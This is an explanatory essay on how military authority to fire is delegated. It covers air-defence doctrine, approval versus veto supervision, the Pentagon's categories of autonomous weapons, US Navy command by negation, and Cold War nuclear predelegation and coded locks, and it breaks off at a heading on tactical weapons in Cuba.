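# Delegating the decision to fire: autonomous agents, subordinate units and the commander's veto

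## Who may decide to fire, and how that authority is passed down

Engagement authority is the right to decide that a force will attack a particular target. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a target, such as one missile against one aircraft or one bomb on one building. In most armed forces, this authority begins with a senior commander, who delegates part of it to people nearer the fighting because nobody in a headquarters can look at every radar track or every truck on a road. The superior sets limits on the delegated authority, supervises its use (sometimes closely, sometimes hardly at all) and remains responsible for the result. Much of the dispute about weapons that can find and attack targets without an operator choosing them concerns whether these arrangements still work when a machine replaces the subordinate.

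Air defence has an unusually exact vocabulary for who may decide to fire and how that authority is passed down. Its crews work with short warning, crowded airspace and ambiguous radar pictures, and their mistakes can kill friendly pilots. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), sets out most of the terms.

### Deciding, identifying, operating and answering

Under the manual, engagement authority belongs to the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in a theatre, who may delegate it to a subordinate commander. Identification authority is the separate right to classify an unknown contact as friendly, neutral or hostile, and classifying an aircraft as hostile does not by itself permit anyone to shoot it down. The highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps identification authority, and missile units help by reporting what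 their radars show. Short-range units, however, normally receive both authorities.

Operating the weapon is a separate job from deciding to fire it. In an air-defence command post, one function makes the decision to engage, and another handles everything from receiving that decision to executing it. The person at the launch controls may therefore have no discretion. In quiet periods a single soldier can do both jobs, which is perhaps why outsiders tend to treat them as one.

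The U.S. Army allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility. A lieutenant with permission to fire is responsible for the shot, and so is the officer who gave the permission.

Command and control can also be held by different officers. An Army air-defence commander commands the missile batteries, which includes organising them and preparing them for the mission. An area air defence commander, typically the head of the joint air component and often from another service, usually has the right to direct their fire. Command of the batteries always stays with the Army, while control of their fire passes from the area commander to regional and sector commanders and sometimes on to a battalion, a battery, a platoon or a single team. The manual acknowledges that this can look problematic, since the Army officer must defend a place but may open fire only under someone else's rules.

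How far down commanders delegate the authority to fire depends largely on how much time there is. A Patriot long-range missile battery typically receives an order for each aircraft by voice and data link. Teams with Avenger short-range missile vehicles and crews who shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds cannot wait for a message to go up the chain of command and back, so their commanders delegate the decision to the lowest level the rules allow.

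In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, columnist Joey Gagnard applies the same distinction to machines. Gagnard argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command, and with it all the responsibility. This fits Army doctrine well on where blame should fall, but it leaves out part of how delegation works between people. Army commanders decide how much authority to delegate partly by how much they trust a particular subordinate, who knows that a bad shot will have consequences for whoever took it. A machine faces no such consequences, so a commander's confidence in it must come from testing and from the limits on its delegated authority.

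### Limits on the grant

*Authorities* (2016), a paper by the Pentagon's joint training staff (Joint Staff J7), describes authority as the "left and right limits" within which a commander has freedom of action. Delegating approval down the chain of command speeds decisions but carries some risk, and the limits are meant to keep that risk tolerable.

A commander can limit the authority to fire by type of target, area and time. The same air-defence unit may have permission to fire at ballistic missiles on its own judgement but need a superior's approval before firing at an aeroplane. Gagnard offers a sample order to a machine for a high-intensity war with no civilians nearby: "Identify and destroy targets in [defined area]." Read literally, that order limits only the area, since it sets no end time and does not describe a target. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*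 (2023) is stricter. It requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended or, if it cannot, to stop or get further input from the operator.

Who may approve a strike can also depend on the expected civilian harm. In the air campaign against the Islamic State, the head of US Central Command originally had to judge how much risk was acceptable in any strike that might kill civilians. The coalition later passed that decision, for the same kind of strike, down to the commander of the task force running the campaign or that commander's deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*.

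A grant of authority to fire may also carry a duty to report. Under the Army's order to "cover" a target, for instance, a unit gets into position to engage and reports that it is tracking and ready to fire, but does not fire. Reporting does not narrow what a subordinate may shoot at, but a superior cannot stop an engagement without knowing about it. The US Navy's command by negation, in which subordinates announce what they intend to do and then act unless countermanded, depends entirely on such reports.

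### Rules of engagement, and one aircraft under three orders

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for American military lawyers, they carry guidance from the president and the defence secretary down to deployed units and help control the transition from peacetime to combat. They permit force without ordering it. The official American definition refers to circumstances in which forces "will" fight, but Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to read that word as "are authorized to". A commander may add guidance that calls for more restraint than the rules require. The rules do not take away a unit's right to defend itself.

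Air defence rules include a weapons control status, which the area air defence commander or a delegate declares for a given area and period. Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

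Suppose a battery guarding a bridge detects an aircraft that is flying level towards it and does not return the electronic code that friendly aircraft send. Suppose also that the rules in force treat an aircraft as hostile once it attacks or takes up an attack posture, and that the battery has authority to engage within its weapons control status.

| What the aircraft does | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
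|---|---|---|---|
| Flies level, sends no code | Battery needs an order | Battery may not fire yet | Battery may fire |
| Dives at the bridge | Battery still needs an order | Battery may fire | Battery may fire |
| Turns and attacks the battery | Battery may fire in self-defence | Battery may fire | Battery may fire |

How much a weapons control status restricts fire depends on the criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile. The U.S. Army lists failure to send a friendly code as one possible ground. In a theatre that adopted that criterion, the battery could fire under weapons tight while the aircraft was still flying level, and a friendly pilot with a broken transmitter would be no safer than under weapons free.

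### Approval, veto and silence

A superior can supervise a subordinate's fire by approval, where nobody fires until the superior says yes, or by veto, where the subordinate goes ahead unless the superior says no. Army air defenders call approval centralised control and veto decentralised control. Under decentralised control, the higher headquarters monitors its units and steps in only when necessary.

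Go back to the aircraft diving at the bridge, and let the battery report that it is ready to fire. If the superior answers yes, the battery fires under either arrangement. If the answer is no, it holds under either. Only when no answer comes do the two part: the battery under approval holds, and the battery under veto fires. The crew, the radar, the link and the superior can all be identical. A superior who always answered in time, and who judged each case with the same care in both roles, would get the same results from both. (Whether people do judge with the same care is a matter for experiment.)

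Deciding whether a subordinate may fire when the commander is silent therefore means choosing which mistake to risk. The Army uses centralised control to reduce the chance of hitting friendly aircraft, and decentralised control to raise the chance of engaging a hostile one as soon as it comes within range.

It is also hard for the battery to tell what a superior's silence means. The superior may have looked at the track and had no objection, or may be busy with another track. The report may never have arrived, or the superior may have said no and jamming blocked the message.

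The orders a superior can use to veto an engagement have different effects. "Hold fire" stops all firing, and crews must also keep missiles already in flight from hitting if technically possible. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" applies to Patriot and to THAAD, a high-altitude missile-defence system, and prevents the system from engaging a specified target while in automatic mode. How late a superior can veto an engagement depends on which of these orders they can send and whether the missile can be diverted or destroyed after launch.

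When an Army unit loses all voice, data link and text chat contact with its headquarters, it switches to what the manual calls autonomous operations, a term that here refers to a human crew that has been cut off. Its commander continues to follow the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier directives, so a crew last told to "hold" keeps holding. The manual also makes this commander fully responsible for the unit's actions, which is a little hard to reconcile with the principle that superiors cannot delegate responsibility. The most likely reading is that both officers are responsible, the unit's commander for the shots and the superior for the earlier orders.

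### In the loop, on the loop, and the Pentagon's categories

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the same contrast by the human's place in a decision loop. A human "in the loop" must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out, while a human "on the loop" watches and can veto it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the two phrases to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

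The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its directive lists "fire and forget" homing missiles as an example. The seeker on such a missile may not switch on until the missile is in flight, and crews rely on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view at that moment. Even a semi-autonomous weapon may therefore engage a target that the operator did not select.

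An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies because nobody has to pick the particular radar it hits.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit, since it can begin an engagement by itself and a superior can block one with "engage hold". But the definition depends on design, so a weapon built for supervision still counts as operator-supervised when the supervisor is overloaded or the link is down.

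The labels also depend on how a force chooses to use a weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each target. One unit could require an operator to approve each strike, while another could let the same drone fire unless an operator vetoed it, with no visible difference between the two.

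The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is not always clear. A Just Security article discusses whether a very broad description, such as any armoured vehicle, could count as a "specific target group". The directive's glossary mostly settles that, since it includes a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. It does not settle the article's harder example, in which an operator sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful that the operator selected those targets in any useful sense. The definitions may change because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

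Official language is already moving towards a human veto. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions count as critical and what the monitoring human can do.

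### Five questions

Categories and slogans leave a lot unspecified, so it helps to ask the same questions about every arrangement, whether the subordinate is a ship's captain, a missile crew or a drone.

1. Who holds the authority to fire? This may be someone other than the person who identifies the target or works the weapon.
2. Within what limits? They may concern the type of target, the area, the time, the expected harm to civilians or the duty to report.
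3. What does the superior see? A superior who receives only the subordinate's own conclusion has little with which to catch an error in it.
4. Can a veto arrive in time? The superior has to notice the problem, decide and get the order through before the engagement is past stopping.
5. What does silence mean? With no answer, the subordinate or the machine will either fire or hold, and somebody has usually chosen which in advance.

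## Command by negation in the US Navy

Command by negation lets many US Navy commanders at sea report what they intend to do and act without waiting for permission. The Royal Australian Navy calls the practice command by veto. It works much like the Army's decentralised control of air defence, but navies also use it for hunting submarines, manoeuvring ships and routine procedures.

### From report to countermand

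The officer in tactical command of a naval force is usually the senior officer present or someone that officer has chosen. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-32* (2018), the American doctrine for maritime operations, this officer can appoint a composite warfare commander to run the force's defence. That commander can put separate officers in charge of air and missile defence, surface warfare and antisubmarine warfare. The Navy calls this arrangement composite warfare.

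A warfare commander's authority covers a type of threat, wherever the weapons are. The antisubmarine commander directs antisubmarine forces throughout the group, including those aboard other commanders' ships (Gillespie, Lesher and colleagues, *Composite Warfare and The Amphibians*, 1992). One officer may therefore control a destroyer's missiles while another controls its sonar, although only one may direct the ship's movements.

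The officer in tactical command delegates these functions in advance, along with planned responses to the threats the force expects. Suppose the surface commander sees hostile attack boats approaching and decides to send two helicopters against them. The surface commander reports the plan, adds "unless otherwise directed" (UNODIR in naval shorthand) and launches the helicopters without waiting for a reply. Further reports follow as the boats turn or the crews find something unexpected. The superior need not answer if content with the plan, but can stop or change the attack if, for example, they know that a friendly patrol craft is in the same water.

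*JP 3-32* requires the subordinate to act "without delay" while keeping the superior informed, so a subordinate who waits for approval is not following the doctrine. But coordinators, who manage shared resources such as aircraft, carry out tasks and may not start an action themselves. The officer in tactical command also keeps close control of power projection, which includes attacks on targets ashore. Command by negation developed mainly as a way to defend ships, and Gillespie and colleagues describe composite warfare as tactically defensive for the most part.

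Officers announced their intentions long before the doctrine existed. On the evening of 24 October 1944, before the Battle of Surigao Strait in the Philippines, Captain J. G. Coward radioed Admiral Jesse Oldendorf that Coward's destroyers would make an immediate torpedo attack if the enemy appeared to the south. *Hardware, Not Humans* (Clarity, 2015) treats the message as a model of initiative. It looks like a report of intent, but Oldendorf radioed approval 15 minutes later, so the exchange doesn't show what Coward would have done without a reply.

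### Why the Navy loosened control

Composite warfare dates from the late 1970s. Captain P. J. Doerr's *CWC Revisited* (1986), published by the U.S. Naval Institute, credits it to Captain Stuart Landersman, a destroyer squadron commander in the Pacific. After Vietnam, the admirals commanding carrier groups concentrated on attacking targets ashore and informally left the staff of the carrier they sailed in to deal with submarines and enemy ships. The carrier's captain was busy with flight operations, so fairly junior officers kept watch on both threats with little guidance. Air defence had had its own commander for decades, and Landersman extended the idea to the other two threats. The reform therefore moved some decisions up to more experienced people, although it is usually described as "decentralisation".

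Speed was the other reason. Doerr had in mind a war with the Soviet Union in which one commander might have to coordinate a battle across most of the Norwegian Sea, with tens of minutes to make decisions. No single person could control such a battle in detail, however good the staff and computers.

Naval writers also defend looser control with a set of historical failures, which vary a good deal in how well they support the argument.

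At Jutland in 1916, wireless allowed Admiral John Jellicoe to direct more than 100 British ships centrally. According to Clarity, subordinates became less willing to act because they feared that their superiors knew something they did not. This is good evidence that officers who expect detailed orders will treat silence as an instruction to wait, but it does not fully explain why the German fleet escaped. Several British ships sighted German heavy ships during the night and did not report them to Jellicoe. That failure would have been just as damaging under command by negation, which depends on reports.

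Convoy PQ 17 was carrying supplies to the Soviet Union in July 1942 when the Admiralty in London ordered it to scatter, fearing an attack by the German battleship Tirpitz. Clarity writes that the escort commander thought clear skies would deter the Germans from exposing the battleship to air attack. German submarines and aircraft then sank about two-thirds of the scattered merchant ships. Tirpitz left harbour briefly after the order but turned back without reaching the convoy, so Clarity is not quite right that it did not sail. The case shows how badly a distant headquarters can misjudge a local situation, even with secret intelligence that the officer on the spot lacks. It does not show that a veto would have helped, because a superior with a veto can still overrule a subordinate who is right.

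In a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942, the American commander, Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan, radioed a rapid series of manoeuvring and firing orders. Clarity, drawing on a review by the president of the Naval War College, says the orders splintered the force and contributed to American ships firing on one another. Virgadamo (2019), in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command*, points to a different problem, that ships interpreted the same signal differently. Fewer orders would probably have helped, but crews who misread an order to turn could also misread a countermand.

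Tassafaronga, fought off the same island later that month, is better evidence. An American force with radar surprised eight Japanese destroyers, and its commander had already reviewed the plan with subordinates. But the commander delayed the attack to confirm the situation, then opened fire with guns before the American torpedoes had finished their runs, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the Navy's peacetime culture. Japanese torpedoes knocked out four American cruisers, while the Japanese lost one destroyer. Subordinates who knew the plan could have attacked sooner if they had been free to, although the early gunfire was a separate mistake.

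Loose control can also lead to disaster. In October 1944, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered Admiral William Halsey to cover the American landings at Leyte, but added that destroying a major part of the Japanese fleet would become "the primary task" if the chance arose. Halsey took his whole force north after a decoy and left the San Bernardino Strait unguarded. The main Japanese force came through the strait and attacked the weaker fleet protecting the landings, which lost six ships and 1,130 men before the Japanese turned back. Nimitz had the authority to stop Halsey, but from Pearl Harbor he did not know that the strait was open and had to ask where the ships covering it were.

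### A veto in the same room

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article for the Australian Army's journal, defines command by veto more narrowly than the Americans do. Under its definition, a subordinate exercises delegated authority within defined limits, in the presence of the officer who delegated it, to speed up decisions. The subordinate is typically a warfare officer in a ship's operations room, carrying out a planned response while the captain listens.

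The article traces the practice to radar. Before the Second World War, captains could see most of what mattered from the bridge and sleep a few metres away. Radar and sonar then produced more information than anyone on the bridge could combine in time, so navies built operations rooms to do it. Aircraft and guided missiles shortened the time for decisions until no captain could stay well enough informed around the clock. So captains began to let trained officers make decisions, usually about weapons, and to intervene only when they disagreed.

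How much a warfare officer may do alone depends on the action, the threat and whether the captain is in the room. An officer may be free to give an authorised reply to a challenge from another warship and tell the captain immediately afterwards. In self-defence, too, the officer acts first and informs the captain later, which leaves no opportunity for a veto. At the other extreme, captains never delegate the launch of Tomahawk cruise missiles against targets ashore. A higher headquarters plans and approves the strike, and the captain can refuse only to protect the ship or its immediate surroundings. (The Aegis combat system on Australian destroyers can also fire by itself within programmed limits unless someone intervenes.)

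Because they are in the same room, the captain can see the warfare officer's display and overhear a radar operator's doubts, which a formal report would leave out. The captain can also cancel an order quickly by speaking, and has been following events before the officer announces a decision. The two have usually trained together as well, and according to the article, command by veto relies on their shared understanding of tactics.

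The article also counts a captain on a communication circuit as present, which stretches the definition. A captain listening from elsewhere hears what people say on the circuit but may miss an argument beside the radar screen. In a dispersed task group, the superior may know only what the subordinate chooses to report.

### How a distant superior runs out of time

Virgadamo points out that a superior can veto a subordinate's action only if they know what the subordinate is doing and can get a message back. Both have to happen within the veto window, which runs from when the superior is told of an intended engagement until nobody can stop it.

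In this example, which uses hypothetical figures, a subordinate starts sending a report 60 seconds before firing. Sending it takes 5 seconds, someone on the superior's staff needs 15 to notice it, the superior needs 25 to judge it, and the staff need 5 to send a countermand. The exchange takes 50 seconds, which leaves 10 to spare.

If a second subordinate reports at the same moment, also 60 seconds before firing, the staff notice both reports together, but the superior can judge only one at a time.

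| Step | First report (seconds) | Second report (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Noticing | 5–20 | 5–20 |
| Waiting for the superior | none | 20–45 |
| Judging | 20–45 | 45–70 |
| Countermanding | 45–50 | 70–75 |
| Weapon fires | 60 | 60 |

The second countermand arrives 15 seconds after the weapon has fired, even though the superior did nothing wrong and worked no more slowly than before. If the second weapon had needed the superior's approval to fire, the same delay would have left it unfired at 60 seconds, which could be fatal if the target was an incoming missile.

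A steady stream of reports causes the same trouble more gradually. If one arrives every 20 seconds and each takes 25 seconds to judge, every report waits 5 seconds longer than the one before it. The countermand for the third report comes just in time, and the one for the fourth comes too late. Dividing the work among air, surface and submarine commanders lets several people judge at once when the threats are mixed, but it helps much less in an air raid, when most of the reports go to the air-defence commander.

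Virgadamo describes a Swedish experiment in which Mats Persson and Georgios Rigas had people fight simulated fires under different command arrangements, with varying numbers of units and time pressure. Command by negation did better overall than directive command, in which the commander gives the orders, but every arrangement did equally badly with many units and heavy time pressure. Simulated firefighting is very different from naval combat, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often a superior would stop a mistaken shot. It does suggest that removing the need for approval does not solve the problem of a commander having too many units to follow. The College of Maritime Operational Warfare's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) similarly warns that more subordinate units mean more decisions and slower reactions.

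Good communications let superiors who are much further away intervene. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Controlling C3* cites Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger breaking off a naval engagement in the Persian Gulf, and warns that being able to control how people perform a task does not ensure that they will do it well. A headquarters ashore may have better intelligence than a ship, but it is outside the ship's combat system. In ballistic missile defence, communication delays are too long for headquarters to control the engagement accurately, according to the Australian article. Headquarters can alert the ship to a missile, but any veto over the engagement stays with the commander at sea.

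If the link fails altogether, the veto goes with it, and nobody above can correct an error or pass on new information. Enemy jamming is only one cause. Fleets often keep their radios off because transmissions can reveal where they are, so a commander may have to choose between reporting an intention and staying hidden. (A machine that loses contact raises the same problem, without a captain aboard to reconsider.)

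### Whether negation is mission command

The American services say they practise mission command, in which a superior explains the purpose of an operation and assigns tasks without prescribing how to carry them out. A subordinate who loses contact can then work out what the superior would want. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2012 that the services' different terms described the same idea.

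In *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, Schaub (2017), an Army major writing at the Naval War College, argues that mission command accepts uncertainty and tries to need less information, while command by negation depends on sending information up to someone who can overrule less well-informed subordinates. This makes the Navy dependent on vulnerable networks and gives its officers too little practice at deciding alone. Schaub goes too far in saying that negation implies a "default approval requirement for all action", because Gillespie and colleagues state that warfare commanders need not seek approval beforehand. Still, an officer who knows that an admiral is watching may wait for a sign of approval, as Jellicoe's captains did.

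Virgadamo is more concerned with the orders themselves. Navy doctrine uses "destroy", "neutralize" and "reduce" for what commanders are to do to a threat but doesn't define the differences, whereas the Army and Marine Corps define such tasks. Virgadamo suggests that an order to "block", meaning to deny the enemy access to an area, would have kept Halsey near the San Bernardino Strait. That is plausible, but wording was only part of the problem at Leyte. Nimitz had given Halsey two tasks and ranked them, and Gillespie and colleagues put most of the blame on that order and on a divided chain of command. More precise wording would not have helped much if the order had still put the wrong task first.

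Supporters reply that the critics undervalue the purpose of composite warfare. In 2001 CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, described it as a quick-reacting and survivable command structure, and warned that the Navy could lose what it had learned about defending ships against fast attacks if it copied the other services. Doerr rejected the charge that delegation stifles initiative, because warfare commanders pass much of the execution down to individual ships. Doerr thought most of the concept's faults came from how rarely the Navy had tried it in realistic conditions. *JP 3-32* treats command by negation and mission command as complementary, and tells commanders to plan in advance for passing on authority when communications fail.

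The supporters are more convincing about the written doctrine. Even Virgadamo accepts that, on paper, composite warfare can work without communications if the commander's intent is clear. The critics' stronger argument is about habit. Officers who can always be corrected have less reason to write careful orders or to practise working without communications. Admiral Scott Swift, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, wrote in 2018 that doctrine called mission command the Navy's default style and that most officers with more than a year in the fleet knew it was not. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Commanding Commanders* (2018) called for command teams able to work "beyond command by negation".

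Between 1956 and 1972 the Navy ran exercises, named HAYSTACK and UPTIDE, in which ships spread out and transmitted as little as possible to avoid detection. According to one exercise report, the exchange of information between the officer in tactical command and the dispersed ships was inadequate. Virgadamo writes that the Sixth Fleet solved this by relying on doctrine and involving subordinates in the planning, so that they understood the commander's aims before the ships limited their transmissions.

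## Nuclear weapons: authority given in advance, and locks

Commanders who expect to lose contact can settle in advance what their subordinates should do, as the Sixth Fleet did before its ships limited their transmissions. American presidents did this for nuclear war from the 1950s, secretly giving a few senior officers permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and nobody could reach the president. Authority granted before a crisis for use under stated conditions is called predelegation. In the 1960s the United States also began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that the troops holding them could not fire them without a code from someone else.

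### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that an "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command and control. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. Deterrence depends on the first requirement, because an enemy would have a reason to try to kill the president if it thought this would prevent retaliation. The second requirement rules out accidental launches and launches by officers acting on their own.

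Safeguards for one requirement tend to weaken the other. To take hypothetical figures, suppose each of two officers at a launch site has a 1 per cent chance of failing to act on a genuine order and a 0.1 per cent chance of trying to launch without one. If either officer can launch alone, the site has a one in 10,000 chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and about a one in 500 chance of launching without one. If the two must act together, the chance of an unordered launch drops to one in a million, but the chance of failing to carry out a genuine order rises to about one in 50. These calculations assume that the officers make mistakes independently, which isn't true when both are looking at the same false alarm.

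### What Eisenhower authorised

Predelegation began with air defence. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, the Killian panel of scientists advising President Dwight Eisenhower wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament against bombers and called for "advance authority for the instant use" of them. The panel thought that small warheads exploding at high altitude would do little harm to people below. Eisenhower approved advance authority for air defence in April 1956.

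In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader advance authorization to use nuclear weapons. It added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It was to take effect only once the Pentagon and the State Department had agreed on detailed instructions, which took more than two years. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reconstructs much of the drafting and finds that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the language.

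The instructions went to the heads of the largest American commands, including Strategic Air Command, which had the long-range bombers and missiles, and the commands for Europe and the Atlantic. The 1957 text had let authority pass as far down as the commander of a numbered field army, fleet or air force, but Eisenhower became uneasy about this. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". That December he worried that authority would pass to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval. He also sent the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the document.

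A commander could use nuclear weapons when time and circumstances "clearly" did not permit a decision by the president or a successor, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The authority lasted only until someone could reach the president again, and each commander had to ensure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation". A 1957 draft of the authorisation also limited the number and size of weapons to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president after any use.

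The conditions still left a lot to the commander's judgement. The draft instructions defined an attack as a major assault that posed an "immediate and vital" threat to the United States or its major forces. James Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, reviewed the draft for the National Security Council and found that a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port would count as an attack. Commanders could assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, although Lay noted that in the Middle East it might belong to someone else. The draft classed firing long-range weapons at attacking forces inside Soviet territory as defence, but Lay noted that this could amount to retaliation.

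The instructions also did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. Burr writes that if Soviet-led armies had overrun those forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

The surviving text of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also covers a loss of communications. It tells the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and to use them to find out whether an attack has happened. The commander may assume an attack on the United States only after establishing that communications are impossible. Censors removed the passages on either side of this instruction, so there may have been further conditions. The commander also had to warn crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before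 reaching their targets. Unlike a ballistic missile, a bomber in flight left time for a veto.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in force, and in March 1964 Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version, which he understood to be basically the same. Bundy (1964), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, summarised it for Johnson as covering four emergencies.

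| Emergency | Need to contact the president | What the commander may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
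| Nuclear attack that has struck the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom to use nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using them was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. Another reason to give commanders this freedom was that they would have little time to telephone Washington when a bomber was approaching.

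When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, talked about predelegation, Johnson said in a speech that the president alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised that this was inaccurate and could be called deceptive, but Johnson did not correct it.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers proposed changing the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford said the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack while the president was dead or missing. Clifford wanted commanders to be able to limit the response and direct it at only one of the two countries, because an attack might be small or accidental. The response to a conventional attack would also be conventional. Walt Rostow,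 the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with Bundy's. Bundy's 1964 summary does not mention China, and it rules out attacking the Soviet Union over an assault on forces abroad. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, suggests that the 1964 orders may have lacked an explicit instruction to spare China. If so, commanders in 1968 might have attacked China even if it had done nothing, a risk that the summary the president read in 1964 did not mention.

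Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether predelegation survived in some form. Unnamed sources had told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that parts of it had survived (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Codes in place of orders

An order not to fire works only if the people who receive it obey it. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. If a superior holds the code, the crew has to get it from that superior, and the weapon stays locked if no answer comes.

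Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for all American nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. In a study attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described two main devices. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset code. Bombs that engineers could not easily refit would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed in order to work. The Davy Crockett, a weapon small enough for front-line infantry, was too small for any device then available. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

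Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

The equipment of 1962 would probably stop an individual from using a weapon without authorisation, and would "deter" troops from doing so. It could not guarantee the fourth aim, because a captor with enough time might work around the lock. To guarantee that aim, the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

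The people who control the codes decide who can unlock a weapon. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the codes, including the American custodian standing next to the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock. A president could therefore install locks and still predelegate by giving a commander both the authority and the codes. A lock also can't stop a bad order from someone who has the code, such as a president acting on a false warning.

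The locks reached some forces late. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready, according to the archive record of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, says that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with a code of eight zeros, already set on a panel in front of them. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, but Blair's evidence is strong. The 1973 manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. According to Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centre, so the crew already had the code, whatever its digits were.

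In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objected that an earlier version of Blair's account confused permissive action links with "use control systems". A permissive action link locks the weapon itself, while a use control system can lock the equipment that launches it. This technical correction does not change Blair's main point that two people in a bunker had everything they needed to launch.

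Strategic Air Command wanted the new code partly to save money. It planned to cut the number of crews and let one of the two officers on duty sleep. Since the sleeping officer could no longer watch the other, the command needed a code from outside.

American missile submarines had no such lock until October 1997. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, retired captain Mel Lyman writes that the submarine force had long called it redundant because launching a missile already took many people. The crew had to verify a launch message by matching it to a sealed code that two people guarded on board, but this check did not physically stop them from launching without an order. In 1992 a government commission recommended locking up an essential part of the system.

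The Navy chose to lock up the captain's launch key, which now sits in a safe that the crew can open only with a combination worked out from the launch message. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either will open it, so a jammed lock can't block a launch. Lyman says the commission rejected the idea of a rogue crew and wanted the safe mainly because the Cold War had ended and because a second code gives the captain more confidence that the order is genuine.

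### Tactical weapons in Cuba

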